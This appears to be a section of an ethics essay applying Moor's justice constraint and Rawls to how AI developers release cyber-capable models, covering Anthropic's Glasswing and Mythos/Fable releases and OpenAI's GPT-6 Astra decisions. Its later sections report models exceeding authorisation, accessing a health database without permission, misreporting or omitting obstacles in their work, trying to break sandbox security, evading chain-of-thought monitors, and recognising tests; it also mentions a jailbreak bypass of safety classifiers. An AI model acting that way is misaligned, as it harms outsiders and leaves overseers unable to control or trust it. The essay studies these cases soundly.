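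On 2 June the company added about 150 organisations. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), they were based in more than 15 countries, and many worked in fields that the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that for most members, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had also received access.

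Anthropic also wrote that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. Even if the number is only 100,000, the programme had reached about one in 500.

### A public version and a sudden suspension

On 9 June, Anthropic released a stronger model in two versions. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, while Claude Mythos 5 went to Glasswing members. Both versions use the same underlying model, but Fable has classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said requests were passed on in fewer than 5% of sessions.

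Anthropic had written a week earlier that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release, but it now judged its own to be strong enough. Outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities, and had found none. The UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short trial.

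Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from using either version. The company couldn't check nationality in real time, so it shut both versions down for everyone. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports that the order came after Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objects that other public models could find the same flaws, and that one narrow bypass shouldn't force the recall of a product with hundreds of millions of users.

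Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the suspension ended. The company trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, around 100 according to reports cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government about access to Mythos 5 for the remaining members, including those abroad.

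Access has widened since then. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic opened Mythos 5's security abilities to more defenders and set up a $35 million fund, again in usage credits, for repairing open-source software. In November Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than its predecessor in early testing.

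### Applying for access today

Since 6 October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three tiers, which all include the Mythos models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms as they stood in early December 2026:

| Tier | Who may apply | Examples of permitted work | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Studying malicious software, confirming that a flaw is real | No default limit | Two days |
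| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on power grids or bank transfer systems, as tests | Up to 25 | None |

Applicants for the first tier need a paid account, proof of identity and some basic security controls. Testing firms applying for the second tier must show a professional accreditation or similar evidence, though smaller firms can qualify with certified staff and a record of recent work. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for the top tier. Customers of Anthropic's business service Claude Security can have Mythos 5.2 scan their code without joining the programme.

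Rejected applicants may reapply after seven days, but the terms include no appeal process. Anthropic may withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

Access is much more open than it was in April. An independent researcher with a passport and a paid subscription can now get a stronger model than the one Anthropic first gave to about 50 organisations. The price of a million input tokens (short pieces of text) has also fallen, from $25 for Mythos Preview once the credits ran out to the $8 listed in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

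### What the head start achieved

The best argument for restricting Mythos Preview is that attackers need to find only one flaw in a system, while defenders have to find and repair all the important ones. If everyone gets the tool at the same time, attackers can use it before defenders finish their repairs. A head start for defenders could protect even people who never use the model, because they receive the repairs in ordinary software updates.

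There is some evidence that this happened. Anthropic reported in a May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had helped it find in a previous version. Those repairs benefit everyone who uses Firefox, most of whom will not have heard of the project.

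The figures for open-source software are less encouraging. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to its maintainers, who had patched 75, or 14%. It had confirmed another 827 but not yet reported them. Some maintainers asked it to slow down because they couldn't keep up. These numbers come from the first weeks of the programme, when most of the usual 90-day period for repairs still lay ahead, and Anthropic thinks its count missed some patches. But it accepts that the shortage of people to check and fix flaws is a problem.

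Anthropic reports that businesses using Claude Security, then running on a publicly available model, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. It says this differs from open-source projects mostly because the companies were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. So an organisation with its own engineers can quickly use early access to protect itself. A hospital that relies on a program maintained by two volunteers may wait months for a fix, which it then has to install.

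In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months. In its own test results from November, a security version of OpenAI's GPT-6 scored 61% on one benchmark, against 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. The two companies' models did different tasks, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests the forecast was not too pessimistic. Three security organisations concluded in a joint report, quoted by CyberScoop, that organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers using AI.

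### Moor's two problems

In *Can Cyberspace Be Just?*, Moor describes two obstacles to justice on the internet. The power problem is that some people, companies and states try to monopolise or control parts of it. The access problem is that most people can't use it. When he wrote, in the late 1990s, fewer than 4% of the world's population were online, and many of the others lacked equipment or couldn't read English.

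Mythos Preview raises both problems. Like internet access, a security tool gives people something they would otherwise lack, but it also protects them from others who have the same tool. Moor counts security among the core goods, so an organisation without access can be worse off in a way that matters to his theory even if nobody has taken anything from it. Attackers may also move on to easier targets. If the 200 best-known companies repair their systems, a criminal with a similar model has more reason to attack a town council.

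Fable 5 solved only part of the access problem. It gave the public nearly all the model's other abilities, a large benefit, but its classifiers blocked much of the work needed to defend against the danger that had made Anthropic cautious. Opus 4.8, which can also find many flaws, answered those requests instead, so the public had some protection, though not the best available.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes two months of lobbying by organisations that wanted Mythos Preview, and points out that selective access also helps both AI companies earn money from their most powerful models. A smaller competitor of the security vendors CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks could reasonably complain that Anthropic had given its rivals an advantage, even if Anthropic chose them only because so many people depend on their software.

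The US government then showed it had more power than the company. For a few days in late June, an American utility could use Mythos 5 to look for flaws in its software, but a foreign hospital running the same software could not. A government may have special duties to its own citizens and may worry about foreign spies, but it is hard to see why an impartial person who didn't know their own nationality would accept a rule that admitted vetted hospitals at home and excluded vetted ones abroad.

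Anthropic complained that the order did not come from a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". That seems reasonable, since the letter gave no details of the security concern and took effect immediately. But the organisations that had spent two months asking Anthropic for access could have made much the same complaint about Anthropic, because it didn't yet have a formal way for most of them to apply.

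Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, calls a related danger "authority without consequence". AI developers know their models best, but they don't bear most of the consequences when something goes wrong in a particular business. This is a reason to doubt that Anthropic alone should choose who gets Mythos Preview, because the harm from an attack would fall on a hospital left off the list rather than on Anthropic. It doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong to keep the model back. Wang's paper is mainly about who should approve the actions of AI agents inside companies, and Wang accepts that developers may need strong control over the release of the most capable models.

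Moor considers the access problem the more serious of the two, because "improper power can always be challenged if people have access". This is plausible for the internet, where people can publish complaints or move to a rival service, but less convincing for AI. A customer who dislikes Anthropic's decisions can switch to OpenAI, but will still be exposed to attackers. A hospital that eventually gets access to Mythos has a better tool, but no more say in who gets the next model.

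### Whether the inequality helps the people left out

Giving some organisations a tool before others is unequal but not necessarily unjust. John Rawls's difference principle permits social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off people as much as possible. Rawls meant it for the basic institutions of a society, so applying it to a company's list of approved users stretches it somewhat. Still, it offers a useful way to assess Glasswing, by comparing how well the least protected organisations do under each option.

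Suppose that rivals will have similar models in a year. With invented numbers, the yearly chance of a serious attack after that might be:

| Policy until then | Member organisation | Organisation left out |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the model | 10% | 10% |
| Members use it and repair only their own systems | 4% | 11% |
| Members use it and share the repairs | 4% | 7% |
| Everyone gets the weights at once | 13% | 15% |

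The difference principle favours the third policy, under which the organisation left out has a 7% chance of an attack. Someone who cared only about equality would prefer the first, although everyone is worse off under it than under the third. The fourth ranks last on Rawls's view, because the organisation left out has a 15% chance of an attack. The second also ranks below the first, since it helps the members but leaves the others worse off, perhaps because attackers look for easier targets. The second and third policies give the same organisations access and differ only in what the members do with it.

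The second policy might have a higher expected value than the first. If an attack on a member would affect 100 million people and an attack on anyone else only a few thousand, protecting the members saves far more people. Anthropic's way of choosing members looks a lot like this calculation. It sensibly directs the tool to the software that most people rely on. Under that standard, a clinic with 5,000 patients and an obscure records system would never get access. The conflict is smaller in practice, because the clinic probably also uses Windows and a web browser and gains when Microsoft and Google repair them, though it gets no help with the records system.

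Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn argue in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that everyone exposed to the risks of developing superintelligence should get a share of the benefits as compensation. The principle also fits Mythos, though Mythos is far less powerful than superintelligence. It bases claims on exposure to risk instead of need, so a rich company left out of Glasswing has a claim, just as a poor clinic does.

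Repairs can serve as compensation, which suits this case well because a patch reduces the risk it compensates for. Money played a smaller part. If Anthropic divided the $100 million in credits equally, each of the first 50 or so organisations would get about $2 million, and several of them are among the richest companies in the world. The $4 million for open-source groups comes to about a twentieth of a cent for each person on Earth. This comparison is slightly unfair to Anthropic, since the credits paid for scans whose results also helped other people. But checking and fixing the flaws took more human effort than finding them, and credits for an AI model only partly relieve the shortage of people to do that work. Paying maintainers would have shared the benefit more directly.

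How much Anthropic owes also depends on which risks it created. It added risk by building a model that someone might steal or misuse, and by showing competitors what was possible. If a criminal attacks a clinic with another company's model, the clinic has a weaker claim to compensation from Anthropic, though perhaps still a claim to help. Sharing the benefits does not amount to consent either, because refusing the patch would not remove the risk.

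### Open weights as the egalitarian remedy

If unequal access is the problem, the obvious remedy is to publish the weights. Nobody would need to lobby a company for a place on its list. A clinic could scan its records system on its own computers without letting Anthropic store its requests for 30 days, as users of Mythos models normally must. Researchers could adapt the model for software that no large company cares about.

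In June, a single government order removed both versions from every user in the world within hours, including people who were using them for defence. No government can do that to a model that people have already downloaded. A hospital in a country with poor relations with the United States may therefore be better off with a slightly weaker model that it can keep than with a better one that it could lose overnight.

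Moor partly supports this position. Like John Stuart Mill, he wants the exchange of ideas to be open to everyone, and he thinks no idea is harmful enough to keep from normal adults. A defender of open weights could say that a model is a kind of knowledge that people should be free to share. But Moor also agrees with Mill that no one is free to harm others, and he insists that what happens inside a computer can be as real as anything else. On that view, a program that takes over a hospital's network can do real harm as well as express an idea.

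The main difficulty with equal access is that much of the harm would fall on third parties who never chose to download the model. A criminal can use the model immediately, but a hospital needs staff, hardware and working patches before it can benefit. When only 14% of the reported open-source flaws had fixes, publishing a model that could find the unfixed ones would have been very dangerous for the organisations that equal access is supposed to help.

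Hosting also makes users easier to identify. Moor compares hackers to the shepherd in Plato's *Republic* who uses a ring of invisibility to kill the king. Anthropic can notice some attacks from its stored records and cut the attacker off. Anyone with their own copy of the weights is closer to invisible, and the developer can't take the copy back.

Open weights would also make access less equal than the name suggests. A bank could run its own copy for hundreds of engineers, while a village clinic without the hardware or staff to run one might get nothing.

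Many open models are too weak to add much danger, so this argument does not rule out publishing them. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss show one way to check this before release. The case for opening a security model should also grow stronger over time. Once defenders have repaired most of the flaws that Mythos Preview can find and users have installed the updates, publishing it would help attackers much less than it would have in April. Until then, wider vetted access and shared repairs seem a better way to help the people left out, provided they actually receive the repairs.

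### How to make vetted access fairer

If a developer published its criteria, organisations would know what they have to show, and everyone else could see whether it treats similar applicants alike. Anthropic has made a lot of progress on this since April. It needn't publish every check, since attackers would learn how to pass them. Its new system moves existing Glasswing members into the top tier, while new applicants must show that they are authorised to test critical systems and explain why the tier below isn't enough. This difference is hard to defend, because even if some existing members meet the same conditions, a fair system would make them prove it too.

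An appeal would matter most when Anthropic withdraws access, because a company might lose its main security tool in the middle of an attack. Applying again after seven days is a poor substitute, since Anthropic also decides the new application and the attack may be over by then. A better procedure would give reasons for a refusal and let someone who wasn't involved in the first decision review it. Anthropic aims to decide most simple applications within two days, so a quick review of urgent cases should be possible.

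Sharing repairs does the most for people who will never qualify for access. At the launch, Anthropic asked its partners to share information with each other "to the extent they're able". It could make this a firmer condition of membership by requiring partners to report any flaw they find in widely used open-source code and help write the fix. Partners would object that this takes time and helps their competitors. But they receive a scarce tool partly because their repairs protect other people, so it seems fair to expect something in return. Reports without fixes could make matters worse, because maintainers already have more reports than they can handle.

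The remaining problem is who decides. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body with members from companies and governments might eventually be the best place for this kind of security work. It has since given the US government a part in reviewing the top tier. That is a check on the company, but it may not reassure a foreign hospital much after June. An outside body would need members from several countries, including some who represent maintainers and small organisations without access. Its members should have no financial interest in who gets access, which would exclude most of the companies that know the subject best, though the body could still ask them for technical advice.

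Such a body would probably be slower than Anthropic, and delays also harm the organisations waiting for access. To limit delays, the developer could approve ordinary applications under the body's rules, while the body hears appeals and decides who gets access to the most dangerous abilities. Developers would have to accept its decisions even when it turned away a good customer or admitted a competitor's customer.

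## Whether the justice constraint changes which releases are acceptable

Publishing criteria, hearing appeals and sharing repairs all take time and money. A developer that does them for the sake of justice may have to give up some benefits, and it could reasonably ask whether counting all the consequences would have led it to the same policy anyway. An example with invented numbers can help answer this.

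### Five options for one model

The units in this table combine different goods and harms, such as lives, knowledge and security, on a single scale.

| Option | Benefit | Expected harm | Net value of one release | Net value if ten developers do the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: vetted access, closed list | 300 | 20 | 280 | 400 |
| C: vetted access, open criteria and shared repairs | 240 | 15 | 225 | 330 |
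| D: public access with safeguards | 1,000 | 200 | 800 | 0 |
| E: open weights | 1,500 | 600 | 900 | −3,000 |

The last column supposes that ten developers have similar models and all follow the same policy. The models overlap, so together they bring only twice the benefit of one. Each release is another chance for something to go wrong, so the harms grow tenfold. For open weights, this gives

2 × 1,500 − 10 × 600 = −3,000.

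The result depends heavily on the assumption about harm. If the harms overlapped as much as the benefits and also only doubled, E would still be the best option, at 1,800.

Suppose that all rational, impartial people reject E and accept A and C, but disagree about B and D. Some object to B because outsiders can't apply to join the list, and some object to D because it endangers people who will never use the model.

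The permissive reading of Moor's constraint then excludes only E, while the strict reading also excludes the disputed policies, B and D. The highest-scoring options are:

| How the developer scores the options | No constraint | Permissive reading (excludes E) | Strict reading (excludes B, D and E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One release | E (900) | D (800) | C (225) |
| General adoption | B (400) | B (400) | C (330) |

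If a developer considers only its own release, the permissive reading of the justice constraint moves it from open weights to public access, and the strict reading moves it further, to vetted access, with a loss of 675 units. Under general adoption, the permissive reading changes nothing, because the sum already rules out open weights. The strict reading still replaces public access with vetted access, but the loss is only 70 units.

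The table shows the best option in each case, but Moor doesn't require anyone to choose the best option. Under general adoption, C is worth more than four-fifths as much as B, so a developer on the permissive reading could presumably choose either. It could choose C because C is fairer, without having to show that B is unjust. But Moor could allow this choice without any constraint of justice, because it depends only on his not requiring the best option.

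### The number of developers

Ten is an arbitrary number. Suppose that benefits stop growing after the second developer, while every further release adds its full harm. With *n* developers, where *n* is at least two, the net values are

- B: 600 − 20n
- C: 480 − 15n
- D: 2,000 − 200n
- E: 3,000 − 600n

| Number of developers | No constraint | Permissive reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|---|
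| 1 or 2 | E | D | C |
| 3 to 7 | D | D | C |
| 8 to 23 | B | B | C |
| 25 to 31 | C | C | C |
| 33 or more | A | A | A |

(With 24 developers, B and C are equally good, and with 32, C is no better than withholding.)

The permissive reading of the justice constraint makes a difference only when there are one or two developers, and the strict reading makes none when there are 25 or more. As more developers follow a policy, the harms grow, so the choice made without the constraint shifts towards more cautious options. In this example, fewer people regard those options as unjust.

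This pattern isn't inevitable. Giving a dangerous tool only to a few rich companies might be both cautious and unfair, in which case increasing the number of developers would not make the constraint redundant. The table also holds people's judgements fixed, although they would probably change. With 20 developers, D has a net value of −2,000, and it might be hard to find an impartial person who still accepts it.

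### When a constraint changes the verdict

In the example, the permissive reading excludes E only because no impartial person accepts it. If E were disputed, this reading would exclude nothing. E would then be the best option for a single release and B the best under general adoption, as they are without a constraint.

E easily becomes a disputed policy. Ten open releases bring 3,000 units of benefit and 6,000 of harm, so a person who gave the benefits more than twice as much weight as the harms would consider the releases worthwhile. Gert's test allows for such differences in weighting. Someone who cared a great deal about access for poor countries, or feared that a few companies would become too powerful, might well accept E. People who differ in these ways would all reject a policy only if it were bad on every reasonable way of weighing its effects.

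More generally, on the permissive reading, Moor's constraint can never exclude the first choice of a rational, impartial person who scores every option under general adoption and cares only about consequences. Her highest-scoring option must be at least as good as withholding, so she would accept it as a policy for everyone. The constraint excludes only policies that all rational, impartial people reject, so it can't exclude one that she accepts.

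The constraint can change a verdict only if one of those assumptions is false. For example, the developer may be scoring its own release in isolation, which is why the permissive reading changes the verdict for one release. A consequentialist who already judges policies by the effects of their general adoption doesn't need the constraint to correct for this.

Or justice may depend on something missing from the score. B and C differ partly in whether outsiders can find out how to qualify, and a count of benefits and harms could easily leave that out. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (Ahn, 2026) proposes a procedure much like Moor's for uses of AI in areas such as hiring and lending. The procedure first excludes uses that violate minimum rights, then compares the rest. Ahn requires an independent justification for these rights and does not let better performance compensate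 for violating them. The proposal is conceptual and has no test results, but the independence requirement is important because if a policy is called unjust only for its bad consequences, the constraint counts the same consequences again.

A consequentialist can respond by counting injustice in the score. Subtracting more than 575 units from D for its injustice would move a single developer from D to C. The penalty and the constraint then lead to the same choice unless D's benefits grow enough to outweigh the penalty. So one can rarely tell from a single decision whether a developer treats justice as a constraint or as a heavy weight, unless the unjust option has enormous benefits.

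The strict reading changes the verdict much more often. It does so whenever at least one rational, impartial person rejects the highest-scoring option and another option remains acceptable. With advanced AI, at least one such person will almost always reject the highest-scoring option.

### When the estimates are self-serving

The remaining assumption is that the person who scores the options is impartial and estimates their effects correctly. A developer that wants to sell its model may be biased and misjudge those effects. Suppose all ten developers sincerely believe that each option causes only a fifth of its actual harm.

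| Option | Estimated net value under general adoption | True net value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 560 | 400 |
| C | 450 | 330 |
| D | 1,600 | 0 |
| E | 1,800 | −3,000 |

Without a constraint, developers who badly underestimate the harms would publish their weights, with disastrous results. Under the permissive reading of the constraint they would choose D and do no good on balance, while under the strict reading they would choose C and gain 330. Underestimating the harms by more than about 22% is enough to make developers prefer D to B, and by more than 75% to make them prefer E to D.

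A consequentialist can treat the constraint as insurance and work out whether it is worth the price. Let *q* be the probability that the developers make this error, and suppose that otherwise their estimates are accurate. The expected results are:

- no constraint: 400 × (1 − q) − 3,000 × q
- permissive reading: 400 × (1 − q)
- strict reading: 330

In this example, the permissive reading changes nothing when the estimates are right. The strict reading is better than no constraint if *q* is above about 2%, and better than the permissive reading if *q* is above 17.5%. A company with a strong financial interest in release might well make such errors more than 2% of the time, though nobody has measured how often.

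Correcting the estimates would be better, but that requires knowing roughly how wrong they are. A constraint can work without this knowledge. Moor similarly warns that good ends can blind people to the injustice of their means.

The constraint protects nobody if the developer also decides which policies are unjust. A developer that underestimates the harms of open weights by four-fifths will easily imagine an impartial person who accepts them. Outsiders therefore need to classify the policies, or at least the developer needs to classify them before it has a product to sell. The constraint also doesn't protect against the opposite error, because a developer that greatly overestimates the harm will choose A, which the test in this example never excludes.

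A consequentialist can accept every part of this defence, because it treats the constraint only as a decision procedure.

### Capability thresholds

Some AI companies have rules with the same structure as Moor's test, although they don't apply the test itself. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each of three kinds of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of threat.

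OpenAI promises not to deploy a model above the High threshold until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk. At the Critical threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, and promises to halt further development until it has specified what those safeguards must achieve. An internal safety group assesses each case by considering the model's capabilities, the risks, the safeguards and the risk from other companies' models. The benefits of releasing the model aren't on this list, so even a model that could cure cancer would still need adequate safeguards.

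On paper, the rule therefore works as a constraint. But it doesn't put a number on "sufficiently", and people excited about a product may decide that a larger risk meets the standard. The safety group also only makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leaders can reject. And as we saw, OpenAI may relax its requirements if a less careful competitor has gone first.

Older industries set firmer limits on risk. Ziosi and colleagues give the American limit for catastrophic aircraft failures as 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. If the risk falls between these two figures, operators must reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable, which involves weighing the cost of each improvement. The British approach combines the two methods by applying a constraint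 to large risks and a weight to moderate ones.

Ziosi and colleagues add that capability thresholds are only a proxy for risk, because they mostly capture what harm is possible and often neglect what makes that harm more or less likely. Thresholds are also poorly suited to harms that performance tests don't reveal, such as violations of fundamental rights. This limits their use as a constraint of justice. If options B and C use the same model and equally good safeguards, both pass, even though one has a closed list and the other has open criteria.

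### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra had crossed the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. This was the first time OpenAI had applied that threshold to a model. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one test, it broke out of a web browser's protections and ran commands on the host computer.

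OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. It then concluded that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm, and began releasing the model on 3 September. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI planned to extend this access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

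A reason works as a constraint rather than a weight if greater benefits would not have changed the decision. OpenAI's main reason looks like a constraint, because OpenAI said Astra could be released once the safeguards were good enough, not once the benefits exceeded the risks. It also accepted some loss of benefit to meet this standard. It expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended, and warned that they might interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security work. Reducing these interruptions afterwards is consistent with Moor's order of justice first and benefits second.

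OpenAI did weigh some of Astra's risks against each other. *Safety overview* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers can often detect misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it answers. Astra has more control over this text and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI took this trend seriously, but stressed that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. This trade-off is compatible with a fixed limit on total risk. Only a separate limit on how hard a model may be to monitor would have blocked the release.

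A constraint is also only as reliable as the tests behind it. In one set of tests, Sol tried to break into the surrounding security systems 56% of the time instead of solving its assigned task, and Astra never did. Six days after the launch, OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to clarify that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. Even in the same setting, a model that passed 100 independent tests could still have a true failure rate of about 3%. Britain's AI Security Institute later found that Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, much better than Sol's 59%, but that still leaves about one request in 12 for the other safeguards to catch.

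The rule may not have bound OpenAI very firmly. In 2025 the company expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, after finding that Astra might have reached that level. OpenAI mentions no completed revision in its announcements of 1 and 3 September. A company that rewrites a constraint just as the constraint begins to apply can make it fit the product. But the 2025 version did not specify the safeguards for Critical models, so OpenAI had to revise it, and the delays suggest that the company took the matter seriously.

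Moor's constraint would probably not have changed this decision on the permissive reading. OpenAI released most of Astra's abilities under something like option D and the advanced cyber abilities under something like option B. The cyber release resembles option B because OpenAI gave no criteria for choosing the testers. Some impartial people would presumably accept both. On the strict reading, OpenAI might have had to keep the whole model under vetted access and publish the criteria.

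The case also shows that the five options are simpler than real releases. A developer can release most of a model's abilities to everyone and restrict the most dangerous ones, so a constraint needn't apply to the whole model. This reduces the benefit lost by satisfying the justice constraint, provided that the restrictions hold.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI said it had dropped its plan to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes continued projects without asking permission, used external tools when this was unsafe, and described its actions inaccurately. It was less "lazy" than earlier models when a task became difficult, but OpenAI had to choose between making it more persistent and keeping it from taking unauthorised actions.

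Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, seemed to treat safety first as a weight and then as a constraint when describing the decision. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Jain as saying that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off". But Jain also said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for reporting its work to users.

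The two statements are compatible if they concern different stages. Developers may trade some persistence for more restraint during training and still refuse afterwards to release any model that falls below a fixed minimum. This is a charitable interpretation, and Jain may have meant only that the problems outweighed the improvements.

The circumstances don't show whether OpenAI applied a firm standard or weighed safety against the benefits of release. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that Anthropic launched a new model the same day, just before OpenAI's annual developer conference. Shelving the model then presumably hurt OpenAI's business, which is some evidence of a firm standard. But releasing it could have hurt OpenAI too, because Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop the company from deploying new models without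 external safety checks, and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI. Customers also already had GPT-6 Astra, so they lost only the difference between the two versions. With so little benefit at stake, even a modest weight on safety could have led to the same decision.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. The company had paused training for its most capable systems after a series of security incidents, and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. The scrapped release had been planned for October, so customers waited about two to seven weeks longer for an update.

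The release of GPT-6.2 makes OpenAI's reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 harder to interpret. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2, which found that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. This resembles one of the two problems that stopped GPT-6.1, but OpenAI still released GPT-6.2. Perhaps GPT-6.2 left out less than GPT-6.1 had and so met the same minimum standard. Or perhaps its other improvements made up for the omissions, in which case OpenAI had been weighing honest reporting against other benefits all along.

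A rule in European transport regulation requires new systems to be at least as safe overall as existing ones. GPT-6.2 might pass such a test because it matched its predecessor on most measures. It would fail a stricter rule that a new model may not be worse in any respect, but so would GPT-6 Astra, because it was harder to monitor than Sol. Thezvi thinks similar scores aren't reassuring, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra. If Thezvi is right, a developer that keeps the same pass mark may be lowering its standard without intending to.

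OpenAI could remove some of the doubt by announcing, before it tests a model, how often the model may exceed its authorisation or misreport its work. Anyone could then check whether the company enforced the limit when a valuable product exceeded it. Announcing the limit would also fit Moor's theory better, because his test concerns policies that everyone knows about.

Moor's example of the defective chips suggests how the constraint might have applied to GPT-6.1. If OpenAI had released the model without telling customers that it misreported its work, the company would have been secretly selling a defective product, and its policy would have failed the test for the same reason as in Moor's example. If OpenAI had disclosed the problem, the policy would probably have been disputed, since some customers might want a more persistent assistant and be willing to check its work. For these customers,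 justice may require a clear warning more than it requires withholding the model.

But a warning to customers doesn't help outsiders whose systems the model might enter without permission. An experimental OpenAI model had already accessed an Australian health system's database, and the patients had not agreed to any terms of service. Misreporting mostly harms users, who can learn about it and choose another product, whereas unauthorised actions can harm anyone. On the strict reading, an impartial person's objection on behalf of those outsiders could have been enough to stop GPT-6.1's release, however useful the model was to its customers.
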